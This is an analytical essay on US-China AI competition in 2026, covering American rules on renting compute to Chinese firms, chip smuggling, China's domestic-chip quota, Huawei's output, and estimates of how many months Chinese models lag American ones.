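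The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue, which is long enough to finish a large training run. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for an owner who plans to run old machines until they wear out. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so past deals may also be at risk.

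Suppliers reacted before any deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in South Korea's Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly can't fill even existing orders from the region. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

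Rented compute makes up between a quarter and just over a third of China's total, depending on whether King's estimate of 670,000 H100e or ChinaTalk's of about a million is right. Replacing it with domestic chips would take most or all of a year's output from Huawei. China is unlikely to lose all its rented compute, since some data centres will get licences and others can claim the recommender exemption. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

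Smuggling may increase as renting becomes harder, and the chips that operators are now selling could end up in China. Trade records suggest that the flow was already large in 2026. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it had been AI servers at the price in the Supermicro case, it would have brought in about 620,000 H100e. Nanos and colleagues also report that China recorded 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded going to China, but this is weaker evidence because much of the gap comes from different recording methods. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures.

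The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips made abroad. American rules presume that an advanced processor ordered from a foreign factory is a restricted AI chip, and the new rule gives designers from restricted countries fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This affects a very important source of "Chinese" chips in 2024 and 2025, since Huawei had obtained millions of dies from TSMC through an intermediary.

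Congress may go further. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, known as RASA, and in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) expected it to move forward. They favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests. One risk is that buyers in Malaysia or Brazil turn to Huawei instead, but this risk is small for now because Huawei says it has no capacity to expand abroad.

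### An 80% quota when chips are short

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that at least 80% of the chips in a planned nationwide network of Chinese data centres would be domestic. According to Trivium China's summary of the story, the network is part of a five-year plan worth 2 trillion yuan. The 80% share applies to this network, although news reports sometimes describe it as a requirement for all new data centres in China.

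A quota like this can raise domestic production if factories have spare capacity and lack customers. When production is already at its limit, the quota restricts imports instead. If at least 80% of the chips must be domestic, foreign chips can number at most a quarter as many as the domestic ones, so

largest permitted total = domestic supply ÷ 0.8

If the quota did cover every new data centre in China, and officials measured it by computing power, companies with 1.1 million H100e of Chinese chips in 2026 could add no more than 275,000 H100e of foreign ones, for a total of about 1.4 million. They couldn't install all 600,000 of the H200s that are in Hong Kong until Chinese designers were making 2.4 million H100e a year, more than twice what they make now. The quota would leave companies with less compute and would not increase Ascend production.

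The effect of a quota also depends on how it is measured. A data centre with 20 H200s and 80 Ascend 950s meets an 80% domestic quota if the quota counts chips, but the H200s provide a third of its computing power. A company under such a quota would want the fastest foreign chips it could get and the cheapest domestic ones. A quota measured by spending would give a different result, and it is unclear from the reports which measure officials have in mind.

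The better argument for the quota is that it would trade some compute in the next few years for more domestic production later. A memory factory takes years to build and pay for, and its owners may worry that the United States will relax its controls and let Nvidia win back their customers. A guaranteed market reduces that risk and makes it easier to invest now.

Beijing's reported instructions on the H200 are easier to defend than a flat quota because they would reserve foreign chips for training and Chinese ones for inference. The scarce H200s would then be used where Ascend chips are weakest.

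### Do the controls help Huawei?

Supporters and opponents of export controls in Washington both want the world to rely on American AI, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, but they disagree about how to achieve it. Supporters, such as McGuire, want to preserve a gap in computing power that China cannot fill. Opponents, including Huang, argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market, with the money and customers it needs to catch up. American officials have also used the opponents' argument. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes how officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to admitting that they allowed H20 sales because the chip was downgraded and selling it would help hold Huawei back. Their comments spread on Chinese social media and did not help Nvidia's image there.

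The effect of export controls on Huawei's chip output depends largely on why Huawei doesn't make more chips. If it lacks customers, keeping Nvidia out of China increases its orders and output, while allowing Nvidia sales would hold it back. If it lacks memory, extra orders would add to its backlog without increasing output.

Almost all the recent evidence points to a shortage of supply. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per H100e, compared with about $40,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT at the price Epoch AI assumes. Part of the premium reflects Nvidia's better software, but few buyers would pay so much for H200s if they could get all the Ascends they wanted. The three companies that ordered RTX Pro 5500s, a weak chip, agreed to pay list prices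 of at least $38,000 per H100e, more than twice the price of the same computing power in a B300.

AI developers have the money as well. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast with The Information's Asia bureau chief, describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as having more money than compute to spend it on. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents, but if they are accurate, one of China's best AI companies was getting chips from any supplier it could find.

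In the short run, supporters of controls have the better argument. Letting in the 600,000 H200s would have lowered prices in China, but Huawei would probably still have sold everything it made. H20 sales give some support for this, since Nvidia sold 1.5 million H20s in China up to April 2025 and Huawei still shipped 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Selling Nvidia chips seems to add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales much.

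American buyers also lose out when Nvidia makes chips for China. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that while Nvidia can't meet all its orders, every chip it makes for China is one it doesn't make for an American customer. The January rule was supposed to prevent this, but if the reports from Hong Kong are right, Nvidia still made 600,000 chips that nobody is using.

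Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which have slower memory and would be much harder to sell if H200s were plentiful. The 950PRs provide 379,000 H100e, a more realistic figure for the "extra home production" in the equation than zero or 1.1 million. CXMT can sell HBM despite its poor yields, and every batch gives its engineers practice. Huawei's software also improves as more developers have to use it.

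The shortage has also let Huawei and other Chinese designers raise prices by 20% to 50%. If increases of that size applied to all of Huawei's expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue, they would account for $2 billion to $4 billion of it. For comparison, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. The extra money helps Huawei less than it otherwise would, because separate controls stop it from buying the best foreign machines. Without those controls, the case for selling chips to China to weaken Huawei would be stronger.

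Huawei's gains would also have to be very large to outweigh what the controls remove. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028, when Nvidia will make nearly 100 million. At its old share of 20% to 25% of Nvidia's business, China would buy 20 to 25 million H100e that year. Even Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Huawei in 2030, 12 to 18 million, is less than that, and some of those chips would exist without the controls. China might not have the money or the data centres for 25 million H100e, but even if it bought only half of what its old share implies, Huawei would need until about 2030 to replace those chips in the optimistic scenario.

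## What compute gaps say about US-China competition

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and spends five to seven times as much on data centres, but the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gaps are easier to compare in units of time. World AI compute has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If American compute grew at that rate, the United States had as much as China has now

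log 7 ÷ log 2.6 ≈ 2.0 years ago

China is about two years behind the US in compute, or nearly three by the 14-to-one ratio for owned compute. A country's total compute is a poor guide to the quality of its best model, though it may be a much better guide to how much work the country can do with AI.

### What "2.7%" means

The most quoted figure for the performance gap is 2.7%, from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It matches a gap in ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's rating.

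As a percentage, this means very little. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters:

expected share of votes for Claude = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time, but the gap in ratings would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. The Next Web compares the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores, not Arena ratings, so the comparison can't show how much the gap has narrowed.

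Later percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. The AI Index had already reported 2.7% in March, so China Daily's figure must be based on a different measure.

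### Counting the lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI calculates one from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the top American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

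Epoch AI measures the lag every day, so the lag grows whenever China goes without a better model. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April (146.8). China was then three to four months behind. No Chinese model scored noticeably higher for the rest of the year, so the lag had grown to more than eight months by the end of December.

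The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, based on its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla.

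| Estimate | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Mozilla, Chinese open-weight models | by September 2026 | 4 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define it differently. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to handle this. One can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, compare it with the next one below, or fit smooth trend lines for both countries. The choice can change the estimated lag by months. The four-month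 lag of open-weight models corresponds to eight ECI points, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, eight points would take nearly seven months. The four-month lag and the 14-point annual rate can both be right if the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026.

The gap between US and Chinese models was smallest in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less. The gap may have widened since, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Z.ai missed its November date for its next flagship model.

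### Benchmarks that hide part of the gap

Arena's voters judge whether an answer looks good, which is a weak test of difficult work. CAISI's results show how much the gap depends on the task:

| Score, % | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
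| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score so close to full marks on the maths test that a better one couldn't stand out. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, which is a bigger difference than the gap between the models. PortBench has far more room to show a difference, and the American models score nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on it. CAISI has not published the test, so developers can't have trained on its questions, but outsiders can't check it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 on PortBench, so the weakness isn't unique to Z.ai.

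Kimi K3 has the same uneven profile. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks in the same month that the model topped Arena's coding test.

Benchmarks thus explain some of the mismatch between compute and performance, but probably not most of it. CAISI's overall estimates include the hard tests and still put the lag at six to eight months, far less than two years.

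### Getting more from less compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in a model's design, data or training that gives the same performance for less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it reduces the compute needed about sixfold a year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. After seven months the saving would be

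6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8

so a Chinese developer seven months behind could match an American model with a little over a third of its training compute. With only a seventh of the compute, it would have to be 13 months behind. Algorithmic progress at this rate can therefore explain a good part of how China keeps up, but not all of it.

These improvements also help China catch up only if Chinese developers discover them independently or learn them from others. American companies now publish little about their methods. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Chinese companies publish more, which helps their American rivals too.

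The national compute ratio is also a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. Epoch AI's data on individual models from 2025 show how loosely compute and performance are linked:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

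Kimi K2 Thinking used a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, came out three months later and scored five points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress. A comparison with Grok 4 makes Kimi's developer, Moonshot, look unusually efficient, because Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi and scored only slightly higher. But GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute. Epoch AI calls its figures for the two American models speculative.

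Efficient models come from the US as well as China. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the American non-profit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this performance to careful selection of training data.

### Learning from American models

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. A developer can buy access to a leading model, ask it millions of questions and train a new model on the replies. The new model picks up some of what the leading model learned with much more compute, so part of the performance of a Chinese model distilled from an American one comes from computing power that counts as American.

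US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training on the answers of American models, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Analysts quoted there say that distillation isn't the only explanation for China's progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may account for Kimi's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer answers to copy. But distillation wouldn't explain GLM-5.2's low score on PortBench, which consists of ordinary programming that American models help with every day.

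More direct evidence appeared in November, when Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This comes from one anonymous source, but if it is true, it suggests that Z.ai relied on answers from American models. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

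The same report shows that compute matters too. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the compute it rents abroad. If each new Chinese model is four months behind on release and a new one comes out every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven, which happens to be Epoch AI's average. If a new model came out only once a year, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten.

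A country with many developers is less exposed to this, because another company may release a model in between. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. But those dozens share a small supply of chips, and the new American rule on remote access affects many of them at once, which weakens Gul's argument. The Information describes the combined pressure as sudden and severe.

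tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips and espionage as well as distillation. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they would slow down as well, and the present lag would be a poor guide to how fast they could overtake.

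The next year should help to separate these explanations, but only partly, because safeguards against distillation and restrictions on rented compute tightened at almost the same time. If Chinese models stay four to eight months behind through 2027, neither distillation nor foreign compute was as important as American officials think.

### What the rest of the compute does

Since final training runs take only a small part of a frontier company's compute, a national total says more about its other uses. For inference, the relationship is close to proportional:

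agents running at once = H100e available × tokens per second per H100e ÷ tokens per second per agent

An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, such as writing and testing software. If, for illustration, an H100e produces 200 tokens a second and each agent uses 50, a million H100e can run 4 million agents and 7 million H100e can run 28 million. A sevenfold compute advantage is equivalent to 13 months of algorithmic progress in training, but it also lets a country run seven times as many agents, and there waiting doesn't help the country with less compute if its rival keeps adding chips.

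How much a compute gap matters depends on the task. Many agents can easily share the work of searching millions of lines of code for security flaws, while a single hard proof may depend more on the quality of the model than on the number of agents. H100e figures also overstate China's disadvantage in inference, since Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic.

Compute could have its largest effect through AI research. If agents design more of the experiments, the size of a company's research workforce will depend increasingly on its chips, which it also needs to run the experiments. A lead in compute could then produce faster algorithmic progress, better agents and a larger lead. If American algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year and Chinese efficiency sixfold, the efficiency gap would be 1.7-fold after one year and 2.8-fold after two, on top of the gap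 in hardware. Copying would reduce the efficiency gap, and so would Chinese developers' use of American models as research assistants, which tilmanr and Schaeffer also count as an American contribution.

The published lags show little sign of such a spiral so far. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an August issue of a newsletter on AI models, says that American companies have a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". Timing may be part of the reason. A company needs about three months to install chips, then more time for experiments, training and testing, so much of the compute behind models released in 2026 dates from 2025. China's share of owned compute was falling during 2025, and any effect should be visible by the end of 2027.

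### Who uses Chinese models

Model use depends on price and convenience as well as quality. The best public data on it come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly use over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

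These shares cover OpenRouter's customers worldwide, so they don't show how much American companies rely on Chinese models. They also leave out people using ChatGPT and other apps, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare prices, which probably raises the share of cheap Chinese models. But the data also leave out companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers. Interconnects mentions AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some of them on internal clusters. Token counts don't measure value either, since a company may send millions of routine requests to a cheap model and a few difficult ones to an expensive model.

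Users outside China can run a Chinese open-weight model without Chinese compute. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips in its own cloud servers, and an American company can do the same. Chinese models can therefore reach far more users than China's own chips could serve, but the money for running a model goes to the server owner, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, may earn nothing.

### Compute and other measures of national strength

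Compute is arguably the best single measure of a country's AI power because every use of AI needs it, two users can't run the same chip at full speed at once, and outsiders can estimate it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American, which offers some support for this view. If Chinese models stayed only a short time behind for another two or three years, while American compute grew faster and distillation was largely blocked, that would be strong evidence against it. So would a Chinese model that led on hard, unpublished tests and not only on Arena.

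China has power to spare but too few chips, so its energy advantage currently has little effect on its AI. That could change if CXMT solves its memory problems. Those who emphasise energy expect electricity to limit American growth before chips limit Chinese growth. Their argument will look much weaker if American compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year despite crowded grids. It would be supported if large numbers of American chips sat idle for lack of power.

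Industrial capacity matters partly because it determines future compute, since China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a manufacturing problem. It also affects what AI is used for. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and a factory with robots can use even a mediocre model. But installation figures don't measure what factories gain from the robots. If Chinese factories don't become more productive as they adopt AI, or if the memory maker CXMT's yields stay low despite heavy investment, industrial capacity matters less than its advocates claim.

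The evidence on talent does not clearly favour either country. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, Stanford HAI reports, and the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. But the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and it produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. If Moonshot's releases slow to one a year after it loses foreign compute, as it forecasts, and its staff stays the same, then talent was not what had kept it close to the frontier.

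Those who emphasise adoption think the most widely used model matters more than the best one. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is wearing down the profits of premium AI with models that are cheap enough and good enough for mass use. This argument fits routine work better than long agent tasks, where a small error rate at each step adds up. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right does so 13% of the time. If customers keep paying several times more for the best American models even when cheap Chinese ones are easy to get, the cheap models are not good enough for the work those customers value most.
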